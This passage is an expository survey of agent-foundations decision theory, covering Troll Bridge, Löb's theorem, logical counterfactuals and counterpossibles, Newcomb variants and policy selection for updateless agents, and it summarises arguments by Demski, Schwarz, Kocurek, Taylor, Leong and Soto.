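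The same thing happens if the agent checks only proofs of up to n characters. The proof that action 1 yields 0 stays short, growing at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, because simulating the agent shows that it takes action 2, and the false premise that it takes action 1 implies anything. But that proof must be longer than n characters, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. So the shorter proof supports the wrong counterfactual, and the difference in length can be arbitrarily large.

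*A Counterexample* attributes the problem to step 3, which reasons from the action back to the search that caused it. This inference is logically valid, but setting the action in a causal graph would block it by deleting the arrow from the search to the action. Nobody has a satisfactory way to do the equivalent in a proof.

### Agents that weigh the risk

An agent that acts only on proofs can't be blamed for staying, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. One might expect an agent with probabilities to do better. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that such agents avoid another obstacle from Löb's theorem, which concerns whether an agent can keep its properties over time. If the agent thinks there is a probability ε that the bridge will blow up, crossing should be worth:

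10(1 − ε) − 10ε = 10 − 20ε

That is better than staying as long as ε is below one half.

*Troll Bridge* shows that an evidential agent doesn't make this calculation. The agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes and probability 1 to anything PA proves. It also has a chicken rule, under which it takes any action it gives probability 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if the payoffs are equal. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

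Suppose again that PA proves L, and that the agent crosses. It crossed either because crossing had the higher expected payoff or because crossing had probability 0. Since PA proves L, the expected payoff of crossing is −10 whenever it is defined, which is worse than staying. So the agent crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that L is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA again proves L.

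Because of the proof, the agent assigns probability 0 to "the agent crosses and gets 10", so all the probability of crossing belongs to "the agent crosses and gets −10". The probability of disaster given crossing is therefore 1, however unlikely the agent thinks it is that its logic is faulty. It would still refuse to cross if the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001, though crossing would then be worth the risk unless it was almost sure to fail. This is a much worse mistake than the proof-based agent's, because even extreme caution can't explain it.

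Exploring at random doesn't necessarily teach the agent that the bridge is safe. Random exploration, like the chicken rule, makes the agent act for reasons unrelated to an action's merits, so the troll in this version punishes it too. If L is provable, the agent crosses only when it is exploring or when the chicken rule applies, and the bridge blows up in either case. Löb's theorem therefore applies again. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds, tossing a coin in those rounds to decide whether to cross. If it crosses in all other rounds, it averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10 = 9.85. If it stays in all other rounds, it averages −0.05, and every crossing it makes ends in an explosion, which seems to confirm that it was right to stay.

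The argument so far assumes that the agent's beliefs already reflect everything PA proves. Demski claims that it also applies to a logical inductor that explores, which might cross for a long time, reliably collecting 10, then find the proof and stop. He leaves out the derivation, so this claim has less support than the others. A reader objected that an agent with limited time might cross sensibly because it hasn't found the proof yet. The argument would then have to cover what the agent can find rather than what PA can prove, which the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't do. Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem but accepted that it would need further assumptions, since a limited search may not find the right proof.

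A learning agent that does no logical reasoning has a milder problem. If the troll punishes exploration, an agent that starts out pessimistic may never learn to cross, but an optimistic one crosses and keeps being rewarded. In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

### Is the agent right to refuse?

Some readers saw nothing wrong with the proof-based agent's reasoning. In one reader's rough summary, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. But another reader pointed out, and Demski agreed, that what an observer should infer from an action may be the wrong thing for the agent to consider when choosing it. The agent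 seems to believe that crossing can make arithmetic inconsistent.

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the earlier smoking lesion problem. In both, a hidden fault makes an action more likely and also causes harm, so an evidential agent avoids the action because taking it would be evidence of the fault. He prefers Troll Bridge as an objection to evidential decision theory because he thinks the usual smoking case is poorly set up.

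Demski also argues that the agent's reasoning is circular, and compares it to that of a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence. She concludes that she will miss the checkmate if she makes the move, so she doesn't make it. Demski thinks she should judge the move by where it leads before taking it as evidence of how well she plays.

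A reader replied that this kind of inference can be sensible, because a player whose skill varies from day to day should be careful with moves that look especially attractive to bad players. Demski agreed, and conceded that this supports the Troll Bridge reasoning if the two cases are alike. He still objected to a narrower mistake, in which a player thinks a move is bad only because she expects to blunder after it, when she expects to blunder only because the move looks bad.

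He could see the proof-based agent as free of this mistake, since it never takes unproved risks and so has an independent reason not to cross. The probabilistic agent is willing to take risks, and its only reason to think crossing is a bad idea is a proof that depends on the agent accepting that same proof. This criticism seems right. Löb's theorem makes the circular argument logically valid, so the fault must lie in using the proved conditional to set the value of crossing.

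Dropping the chicken rule would remove the troll's reason for blowing up the bridge, but it would bring back spurious proofs, which are a much more common problem than trolls. An agent could also avoid the problem by treating its own proofs as less than certain. Demski considers this unprincipled, because an agent that then came to trust its proofs more fully would have better beliefs but make worse decisions.

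### Demski's 2021 proposal

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looks for an agent that believes everything it proves and still crosses. He starts from his own argument that anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional expectations will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That argument seems to favour EDT, but Troll Bridge shows that an agent shouldn't predict the consequences of crossing by conditioning on it. He therefore has the agent keep two separate sets of expectations, which agree in situations that really occur but may differ in hypothetical ones.

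Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it acts on them. Now suppose, as in the Troll Bridge argument, that PA proves L. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation doesn't have to change, so it may still cross. If it does, it crosses because crossing looks best, which isn't a bad reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. A proof of L therefore no longer makes L true, and Löb's theorem can't be used to derive L. Since the argument for L fails, the conditional expectation for crossing can be 10 as well. The two expectations differ only under the supposition that PA proves L, which turns out to be false.

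The troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that this would punish everyone who doesn't choose as EDT does, and EDT doesn't cross. Nobody could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer look foolish.

The proposal needs some rule that makes the two expectations agree in practice. Eisenstat had favoured a permissive theory, under which almost any counterfactual beliefs are rational if they match what happens when the agent does take the action. He later came to accept Demski's betting argument against it. The permissive theory also learns badly. Demski's example is a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. A physical hypothesis treats the forecast as fixed, and a logical hypothesis treats it as following the choice:

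| p | Physical: one box | Physical: both | Logical: one box | Logical: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| ½ | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Suppose p is ½ and the agent takes one box and receives $10. The logical hypothesis predicted this and the physical one didn't. But once p rises to 1, the physical hypothesis also predicts $10 for taking one box, and it predicts $11 for taking both. If most of the money in a logical inductor's market backs the physical hypothesis, the price of taking both boxes settles near $11, and traders who bet on $1 lose. Nothing corrects that price, because the agent never takes both boxes and so never sees what they would have paid. A reader doubted that those traders must lose, since the market could set other prices for an option that never pays out. Demski said that he hadn't proved they would, but had tried to show the opposite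 and failed.

One remedy would be a special conditional bet that the market refunds if the agent doesn't take the action. An ordinary conditional bet combines bets on whole sentences, so a proof of L immediately makes a bet on "the agent crosses and gets 10" worthless. The special bet would be a single contract whose price wouldn't respond to the proof. A trader who bet on an explosion could profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge really blew up. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack" and hadn't worked out the details. The agent would probably still need a chicken rule.

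Another reader objected that the agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence, since it would expect 10 from crossing even after proving that it would get −10. Demski accepted this as necessary for the agent to cross. He wants agents to learn counterfactuals from what happens when they act, so an agent that has often crossed similar bridges safely should expect to do so again. If the method works, the agent will never find a proof that crossing yields −10.

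The most serious objection is that the troll could instead blow up the bridge if the system that produces the counterfactuals is inconsistent. That system presumably draws inferences somewhat as PA does, so the original argument would then apply to it. Demski called this a serious concern and hoped to avoid it by putting very few logical constraints on counterfactuals, but he conceded that an agent with unfortunate starting beliefs might still refuse to cross. His proposal allows a rational agent to cross but does not show that refusing is irrational.

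Demski had no axioms that would make the two expectations converge, and no theorem describing what such an agent would learn. A later commenter on his post reported a theory of counterfactuals under which an agent crosses the bridge, cooperates with a copy of itself, and can take one box in Newcomb's problem. The commenter hadn't fully formalised the theory, which also lacked an account of learning.

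## Supposing something possible instead of a false theorem

An agent whose program is fixed can suppose that the program returns a different output, which is impossible, or that the agent has a different program, which is possible. Several authors prefer the second supposition. Newcomb's problem is a good test if the agent has read its own source code. Suppose it runs S and has worked out that S(X) = 1, so it will take one box. A perfect Predictor scanned the agent this morning. To compare its options, the agent needs to know what it would get by taking both boxes.

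### A different kind of agent

Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem". This is an ordinary contingent claim because some possible agents take both boxes, and it doesn't matter whether those agents follow FDT. The supposition is impossible for Yudkowsky and Soares only because their agent remains certain that it follows FDT whatever it supposes. Schwarz complains that they give no reason for keeping that certainty.

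Schwarz is wary of impossible suppositions partly because mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. An FDT agent that reasoned like this could derive any conclusion from the contradiction, by the principle of explosion. He adds that a claim about what FDT outputs isn't tied to any time or place, and that philosophers have good models only for supposing specific events.

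In the test case, an agent that takes both boxes runs some program other than S. If it was already running that program this morning, the Predictor scanned it and left the opaque box empty. Taking both boxes would therefore yield $1,000, so the agent running S takes only the opaque box.

The drawback is that the agent must set aside something it is certain of. It can't do this by conditioning, because it assigns probability 0 to taking both boxes. It needs a rule for choosing which possible agent to imagine, like the rules causal decision theorists use to evaluate "if the agent were to do A".

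The word "already" also matters, because it is also possible that something altered the agent's program after the scan. In that case the box still holds a million and taking both yields $1,001,000. Causal decision theorists can therefore avoid impossible suppositions as well. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse them of changing the act while holding the decision function fixed, but Schwarz says that when he imagines someone taking one box, he imagines their decision function returning "one box".

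Ordinary English leaves open which past to imagine. Schwarz thinks that if the opaque box is empty, the natural answer to "what would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get nothing. He accepts that if the Predictor is very reliable, the question also has a "backtracking" reading, which revises the past to fit the act. On that reading, you would get a million.

### "My algorithm" and the algorithm S

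Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops a similar idea. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He first claims that "if my algorithm returned 2" has two readings, just as "if the winning lottery number were 7" does. The lottery phrase usually means "if a different number had won", which is possible. It could also mean that the number that actually won, say 12, was equal to 7, which is impossible. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* and the second *de re*.

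On the *de dicto* reading, "my algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent would be using in the supposed situation. Kocurek says this reading is arguably enough to give the verdicts FDT's defenders want in the standard cases, including one-boxing. It also suits people better, since most don't know what algorithm they use and their calculations should reflect that uncertainty.

The impossible reading becomes unavoidable only under an assumption Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let M be the agent's algorithm, whatever it may be, and let S be the one it actually uses. The agent satisfies Robustness if it stays certain that M is S both when it supposes that M returns a and when it supposes that S returns a. The two readings then collapse into one:

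1. Suppose M returns 2. By Robustness, M is still S, so S returns 2.
2. Suppose S returns 2. By Robustness, M is still S, so M returns 2.
3. Each supposition therefore makes the other certain. Kocurek assumes that two such suppositions have all the same consequences, so supposing that M returns 2 is no different from supposing the impossible.

He thinks people rarely satisfy Robustness. Someone might satisfy it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist might be sure she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. The assumption is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own code, the kind of agent FDT was designed for.

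Even an agent with complete self-knowledge, though, needs some further reason to suppose the impossible. The test agent is certain that it runs S, but Robustness requires it to stay certain of this even when it supposes that it takes both boxes. Certainty alone doesn't commit it to this, since a woman who knows that her car is red can still suppose that she had bought a blue one. Kocurek notes that Robustness also violates Daniel Nolan's proposed condition that every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world. Under that condition, an agent supposing that its algorithm returns 2 should imagine having a different algorithm.

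Kocurek's second claim is that the problem can be solved even if Robustness holds. He lists three kinds of theory that could interpret "if S returned 2":

- Similarity accounts add impossible worlds to Stalnaker's possible ones. The agent looks at the nearest worlds where S returns 2 and checks what is in the box.
- Grounding accounts add mathematical facts to a causal graph, much as FDT does.
- Counterconventional accounts, which Kocurek favours, replace the impossible world with a change in what words mean.

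Any of these must answer Schwarz's worry that beliefs revised by an impossible supposition are no longer coherent probabilities. An agent that supposes "A and not A" is true gives probability 1 to both A and "not A", although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers by separating the agent's "not" from the theorist's. Within the supposition, the agent's "not" may have a deviant meaning that lets "not A" be true alongside A. The theorist's "not A" still means that A isn't true, and its probability is 0. The agent's revised beliefs can still satisfy the axioms of probability, because those axioms apply to the theorist's words.

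The same idea lets the agent evaluate counterpossibles. It considers pairs of an interpretation and a world that make "S(X) = 2" true, then checks whether "the opaque box is empty" is also true there. In one such pair, "S" names a program that takes both boxes. If "the Predictor ran S" is still true under the new interpretation, the box is empty. But if the agent refers to the Predictor's program by another name, whose meaning hasn't changed, the box may be full. Kocurek has shown that such beliefs can be coherent, which is easier than determining which reinterpretations are reasonable. He says that only some are, that this depends on context, and that the problem of counterpossibles therefore "lingers".

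### Conditionals without counterfactuals

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor first considers doing without counterfactuals. On this view, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. While deciding, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can reason with the "if P then Q" of ordinary logic.

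In Newcomb's problem, the agent believes the forecast matches its choice. It infers "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and "if I take both, I get $1,000", so it takes one box. Both sentences are about the actual world, so the agent doesn't have to imagine a different program or a different scan.

This is essentially the method of proof-based UDT, so it has the same trouble with spurious proofs, and the chicken rule that prevents them brings back the Troll Bridge problem. The test agent would also have to choose before working out that S(X) = 1. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to a later model of Taylor's, attributes spurious proofs to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one, and describes the limits of this substitution as unsurprising.

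*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends a framework in which an agent never has to consider events it thinks are impossible. This avoids absurd conclusions about taking both boxes, but it also leaves the test agent unable to consider two-boxing, the option that one-boxing was supposed to beat.

Taylor also finds that someone who has already run S can't use plain conditionals to assess its choice, because for that observer every conditional about the rejected option is vacuously true. A commenter replied that the agent who knows more is simply "more right". The better-informed observer is more right about what S will do, but still can't say whether S chose well. An agent using the method also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen the coin.

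### Source code that depends on the policy

Taylor illustrates her second proposal, which she preferred when she wrote the post, with a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. This seems to require a world where A returns Y, and no such world exists. Taylor thinks the robot has overlooked that taking Y on seeing "A" would be a different policy, and one program can't produce two policies. If the robot had that policy, its code would have been something else, perhaps "B", so it wouldn't have seen "A".

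This approach gives up the assumption that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions, but it lets the test agent use everything it has proved. The theorem S(X) = 1 is about S, and an agent that takes both boxes doesn't run S, so the theorem implies nothing absurd about that agent. The Predictor would have scanned that agent's program instead and left the box empty. The test agent therefore takes one box, without needing a chicken rule.

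This approach requires deciding what the other program is. One commenter proposed a program exactly like S except that it returns 2 in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea but called inserting special cases a "stupid" way to construct the alternative, and a troll could punish it. If the code were different, its programmers would also have had to write something else. Taylor traces that difference back to random events, the initial conditions of the universe or even the laws of physics.

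Demski objected that such a world might be nothing like the real one. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a program that goes right despite long experience of these payoffs. Demski considers a series of programs that normally go left. After at least N turns, the Nth program goes right whenever it has done so at most 1/N of the time. If one in ten of these programs belongs to a strange world with an enormous payoff, the agent will probably find one it would rather be by about N = 10. It then imitates that program by going right about a tenth of the time, and averages 9.5 instead of 10.

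Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason. Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger still, because a logical counterfactual requires a program that maximises payoff to go right and still be maximising payoff. It is easier to imagine that the agent wants something else or isn't a maximiser. That is a fair point, but the agent can still prefer an action because the world it imagines is better for reasons unrelated to its choice. Demski found the proposal more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail in this way. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent might imagine a two-boxer in a world where the boxes hold different sums or the Predictor fills them by another rule.

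### Forgetting what one will do

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) has the agent set aside some of what it knows. A complete description of a deterministic agent and its surroundings leaves only one action the agent can take, so asking what it should do has a trivial answer. Erasing part of the description leaves several complete stories, each of them consistent. Leong calls these raw counterfactuals, and one can compare how the agents in them fare.

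Leong thinks CDT approximates these stories. A CDT counterfactual describes someone who has been a defector all her life and then "magically" cooperates at the moment of choice. This is usually harmless, because changing her past to fit her choice would not affect the payoff. In Newcomb's problem it would, because the Predictor examined part of that past.

The agent must erase any knowledge that settles its choice. The test agent forgets which program it runs and that it maximises utility, since either could settle the choice. It remembers the boxes, the payoffs and that the forecast matches the agent, whoever the agent turns out to be. In the remaining possibilities, agents that take one box get $1,000,000 and agents that take both get $1,000, so Leong endorses one-boxing.

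If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, it must forget that as well, because a perfect Predictor shows the million only to agents that will take one box. A two-boxer can therefore never face a full box, so it is unclear what the Predictor would be predicting about a two-boxer. To address this, Leong has the Predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents a full box, even if the agent could never be in that situation.

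This approach makes the five-and-ten problem easy. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its average payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. Leong sees the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its choice.

An agent can forget too much about itself to evaluate its options. Suppose that after taking one box the agent may choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while after taking both it may choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten it is a maximiser can't predict what it would pick later, so two-boxing could leave it with anything from $1,000 to $10,001,000. Leong has the agent compare policies that cover the choice of boxes and both possible later choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, since one-boxing yields at most $1,002,000.

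A commenter objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong conceded that he hadn't thought much about how to choose what to erase. He first wanted to define a good decision from an outside observer's viewpoint, while the commenter wanted a method the agent itself could use.

The commenter also argued that considering an action can be meaningful even when you know you won't take it. Suppose a Predictor cooks you only meals that it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it. You should still be disposed to refuse, because that disposition stops the Predictor from cooking the dish. Leong's method can reach the same answer by erasing your observation of the dish, but you must first realise that this is the observation to erase.

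### What stays the same about the Predictor

Each proposal that imagines a different agent has to keep something about the Predictor fixed. If the forecast is kept fixed, the agent takes both boxes. To get one-boxing, the proposal must instead keep fixed the Predictor's accuracy, its rule for filling the box, and the fact that it scanned whatever program the agent had. This is reasonable when the Predictor did scan the agent, because a different program would have produced a different scan.

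Now suppose that the Predictor has never examined the agent. It wrote a program of its own, which happens to be identical to S, and it fills the opaque box if that program returns 1 on X. The agent knows all this. For FDT nothing important has changed, since two calculators can agree even if their makers never met. Working through the proposals gives:

| What the agent considers | Predictor scanned the agent | Predictor has S by coincidence |
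|---|---|---|
| S returning 2 (FDT) | One box | One box |
| Being another kind of agent, or "my algorithm" read *de dicto* | One box, if the difference predates the scan | Both boxes |
| Plain conditionals | One box | One box |
| Code that depends on policy | One box | Both boxes, unless the Predictor's program changes too |
| Forgetting its choice | One box | One box, if it remembers that the programs match |

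The two-boxing entries arise because the Predictor's copy doesn't change, which is also why the earlier repair of replacing the agent with another program failed. But if S reasons this way, both S and the Predictor's program return 2, and the agent opens an empty box. Plain conditionals avoid the mistake because they keep the agent's knowledge that the two programs are identical. Leong's agent avoids it by remembering the match while forgetting the output, but that requires knowing which processes are linked in this way, which is the problem he set out to solve.

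Perfect coincidences of this kind must be rare, but copies with a shared origin are not. When two robots from one factory play the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of them can suppose that it has a different program. The same robot could have a different program for either of two reasons. The factory's design might have been different, in which case the other robot has the new program too and cooperating is better. Or the difference might come from a fault in this one machine, which leaves the other robot unchanged and makes defecting better.

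## How much proved mathematics to ignore when deciding

More computing power can leave an agent worse off. *Agent simulates predictor* is a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has much more computing power than the Predictor. The agent can run the Predictor's program and see the forecast before choosing. The Predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can prove things about the program from its code.

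Suppose the agent computes the forecast and treats it as settled. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, as in CDT's calculation for Newcomb's problem, so the agent takes both. The Predictor can prove this without repeating the agent's long calculation, so it forecasts "both" and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000.

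In the version for proof-searching agents, the Predictor reasons in a stronger theory than the agent. The agent can therefore compute the forecast but can't prove it correct. From the forecast "both", the agent derives "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". The chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent has no proof that rules out either action.

The opaque box was empty because the Predictor could prove how the agent would use its knowledge of the box's contents. A causal decision theorist would still say that the agent chose correctly, since it knew the box was empty. An agent that always takes one box finds the forecast "one box" when it runs the Predictor, and then has to leave behind $1,000 that it knows is there. To do this, it must be logically updateless, which means evaluating its choices using the beliefs it held before it worked out certain mathematical facts.

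### Mugging on a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging has a mathematical version where a digit of pi replaces the coin. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* considers a series of rounds that use consecutive digits. On an even digit the Predictor asks for $100, and on an odd one it rewards a would-be payer with $10,000. Even and odd digits appear to be equally common, so over many rounds the averages are:

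always pay: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

always refuse: 0

An agent that has computed that the digit is even sees only a loss of $100 in paying. A correct theory of logical counterfactuals wouldn't change its mind, because no sensible theory would imply that the digit would be odd if the agent paid.

The post's remedy is average decision theory. In each round, the agent calculates the average payoff that each strategy on a finite list would have earned so far. It switches only if another strategy's average beats that of its current one by more than a small margin ε. If these averages converge and early mistakes stop mattering in the long run, the agent's own average ends up within ε of the best strategy's. In the series above, the agent learns to pay.

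The result depends on which rounds belong to the series. If the series contained only rounds with even digits, paying would average −100 and the agent would learn to refuse, although each request would be the same as before. The post compares choosing a series to choosing a prior in UDT, and suggests preferring the broader series when nothing favours a narrower one.

Using a prior instead of a series requires deciding how much mathematics the prior should include. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) asks what an agent should do if the mugging depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. For example, suppose the number N has 100 digits. The Predictor asks for $100 if N isn't prime, and rewards would-be payers with $10,000 if it is. If p is the probability that N is prime, being a payer is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p). The agent could evaluate this at several stages:

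| What the agent has worked out about N | Probability that N is prime | Value of being a payer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its length | About 1 in 230 | −56 |
| N is odd | About 1 in 115 | −12 |
| N is odd and not divisible by 3 | About 1 in 77 | +31 |
| N isn't prime | 0 | −100 |

The agent should pay only at the third stage, and no rule identifies that stage as the right one.

In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested using the Predictor's state of ignorance instead of the agent's. Suppose the Predictor asks for $1 and says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to someone who would hand over the $1 when it isn't. The agent has always known that the second prime is 3. The post's author replied that the Predictor's beliefs can't justify paying, because the agent would be giving up money for a world it never thought likely. The reader came to agree,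 and added that how the Predictor chooses its statements also matters. If it searches for complicated falsehoods, the agent should refuse even when it isn't sure they are false. But if the Predictor is equally likely to pick true and false statements, the author thought that paying even on an obvious falsehood might be part of a policy that does well on average.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage

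In Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), the agent decides in advance, while it is still fairly ignorant, how to use what it will learn. On its nth problem, it has time to run a logical inductor for n days. It first chooses a policy using the inductor's beliefs on an earlier day, f(n):

1. The agent runs the inductor for f(n) days.
2. It uses those beliefs to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action.
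3. It picks the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor for the full n days and gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen policy, which returns the action.

If f(n) were log₂ n, an agent facing its millionth problem would choose its policy using its beliefs from day 20. One policy it could choose is to take whichever action looks best according to its later beliefs, so it can still use everything it learns. Another is to pay whenever the Predictor asks, whatever the digit turns out to be.

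The list of policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one. It has to grow slowly, because if it contained many policies that the inductor had barely assessed, the one with the highest estimate would often be overestimated. With a slowly growing list, traders in the inductor's market can profit by betting against overestimates, which corrects them. The agent also occasionally tries policies pseudorandomly, which solves the five-and-ten problem as before.

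In the mugging on a digit of pi, the agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). On that day, both the reward and the cost are still possible, and the policy of paying has the higher expected payoff.

In agent simulates predictor, the early stage must be short enough for the Predictor to reproduce it. The Predictor then responds to the policy the agent chose, so a policy of one-boxing earns the million. Suppose the Predictor fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050. If the Predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the best policy is always to take one box.

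The same approach makes the agent ignore the termite letter, as FDT does. Demski guesses that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent might cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent, which would lead two such agents towards cooperation. But this isn't an equilibrium, because each would gain by cooperating slightly less.

In another of Demski's examples, a creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs the agent's program only after establishing that it will plant them. The agent doesn't value flowers and loses utility by planting them, but never existing would be worse. With policy selection, the agent plants them if it doesn't yet know it exists when it chooses its policy on day f(n). If its inductor begins with axioms about itself, or receives sense data by then, the agent already knows that it exists and has no reason to plant anything.

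Demski thinks that Troll Bridge defeats policy selection. A small f(n) delays the proof that crossing leads to disaster, but f(n) keeps growing, so the early stage eventually finds the proof and the agent stops crossing. He only sketches the argument, and one reader doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money strongly favoured crossing. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money as soon as the theorem prover showed that crossing was bad, at least in inductors that immediately give proved sentences probability 1.

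### Too early or too late

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on choosing f. If f(n) grows quickly, the early stage will have computed many of the digits it should have ignored. If it grows slowly, the agent pays on more of these digits but takes longer to reach sensible policies, because it chooses them using cruder beliefs. He doubts there is a principled way to choose f, but he would be surprised if nothing formal could be said about the choice.

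A reader suggested adding another level, where beliefs from day f(f(n)) determine how to use those from day f(n). Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra levels can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off, since relying on very early beliefs leads to more foolish decisions. In Soto's view, finding a stage at which the agent has learned enough but not too much requires already knowing which information to use. Unless the agent is lucky in its prior, it could find that out only by thinking hard, and it would then have learned the facts it was supposed to ignore. Soto therefore thinks no solution works for every prior, and researchers should study the priors that people actually have.

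A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* found a related difficulty for agents that search for proofs. In this model, the agent checks short proofs, the Predictor checks medium-length proofs, and only a long proof can determine the digit. The Predictor pays out on an odd digit if it finds a proof that the agent would have paid on an even one. The agent chooses the action with the highest total payoff across the even and odd cases.

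1. Medium-length proofs are enough to simulate the agent, and this fact has a short proof. The agent can therefore prove that paying yields −100 on an even digit and 10,000 on an odd one, a total of 9,900.
2. For refusing to look better, the Predictor would have to find a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even.
3. If the agent refused, there would also be a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the digit is odd. This contradicts the assumption that only a long proof can settle the digit, so the agent pays.

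The agent can't follow this argument, because it can't prove that the digit is hard. As far as it can prove, a medium-length proof might show that the digit is odd, in which case the Predictor would pay everyone. The agent pays only because it never works out what refusing would yield. The post's author replied that a logical inductor could guess from experience or cryptography that a digit is hard to compute. The commenter agreed that this might work and proposed that the agent spend a small fixed time choosing a successor program to run. This is close to policy selection, so it again requires deciding how long the agent should think first.

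### Who receives the gains

*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates two kinds of problem that policy selection treats alike. In agent simulates predictor, the agent that takes one box collects the million itself. The post calls this "all-upside" updatelessness, because the agent is better off in the same situation where it decides. In counterfactual mugging, which the post calls "mixed-upside", the agent that pays gets nothing back. The gains go to alternatives it no longer thinks are real, and whether they outweigh the cost depends entirely on the prior.

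One reader objected that in both cases the gains go to a different possible self. If an agent calculates that the opaque box is empty, taking one box won't fill it. An agent that reliably takes one box never gets that result. But paying in a counterfactual mugging doesn't prevent the situation where the agent pays. The author accepted this and described the contrast in terms of commitments. Committing to one-boxing replaces a bad outcome with a better one however the odds shift, while committing to pay the mugger is a gamble.

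The distinction matters for mathematical facts because it is unclear what an agent's real prior over them is. An agent can one-box without settling that question, but not pay on a digit of pi. The post therefore suggests two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for all-upside problems and one with weaker guarantees for the rest. Years later, its author reported that this division hadn't yet led to much progress.

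### Races to commit first

Deciding what to ignore is harder when another agent is doing the same thing. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Suppose the payoffs are:

| First driver | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 2 each | 1 for the first, 3 for the second |
| Goes straight | 3 for the first, 1 for the second | −10 each |

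A driver who finds out what the other will do and then makes the best response never crashes. But an opponent who knows this will go straight, so the flexible driver gets 1. A driver who commits to going straight gets 3 if the opponent gives way and −10 otherwise. If the opponent gives way with probability q, committing has an expected payoff of 13q − 10, which is more than 1 when q is above about 0.85. If both drivers start out with q at 0.9, each expects 1.7 from committing, so both commit and they crash.

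This kind of contest is called a commitment race. Either driver might have discovered the danger by thinking longer, but thinking longer also has a drawback. A driver who works out that the opponent has committed has a reason to swerve, and an opponent who foresees this has a reason to commit early.

Soto thinks that updatelessness leaves most strategic problems unsolved, even for extremely intelligent agents. An updateless agent never has to avoid information, because its policy already specifies how to respond to whatever it learns. But it chooses that policy using a prior formed before it had thought much about its opponent, and nothing ensures that two agents with different priors will choose compatible policies. Greater intelligence may not help, because an agent's opponents may become harder to predict as fast as it becomes better at predicting. Soto accepts that agents can still cooperate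 if they begin with enough confidence in one another, and that most thinking may turn out to be safe.

As a simple compromise, agents could ignore their observations when choosing a policy but use every calculation they have made. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking, and they would still pay when the mugger tosses a coin. But they would refuse to pay when the mugger uses a digit of pi they already know, and they would take both boxes in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. They might also do worse against opponents that committed before calculating.

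### Priors that stay wrong

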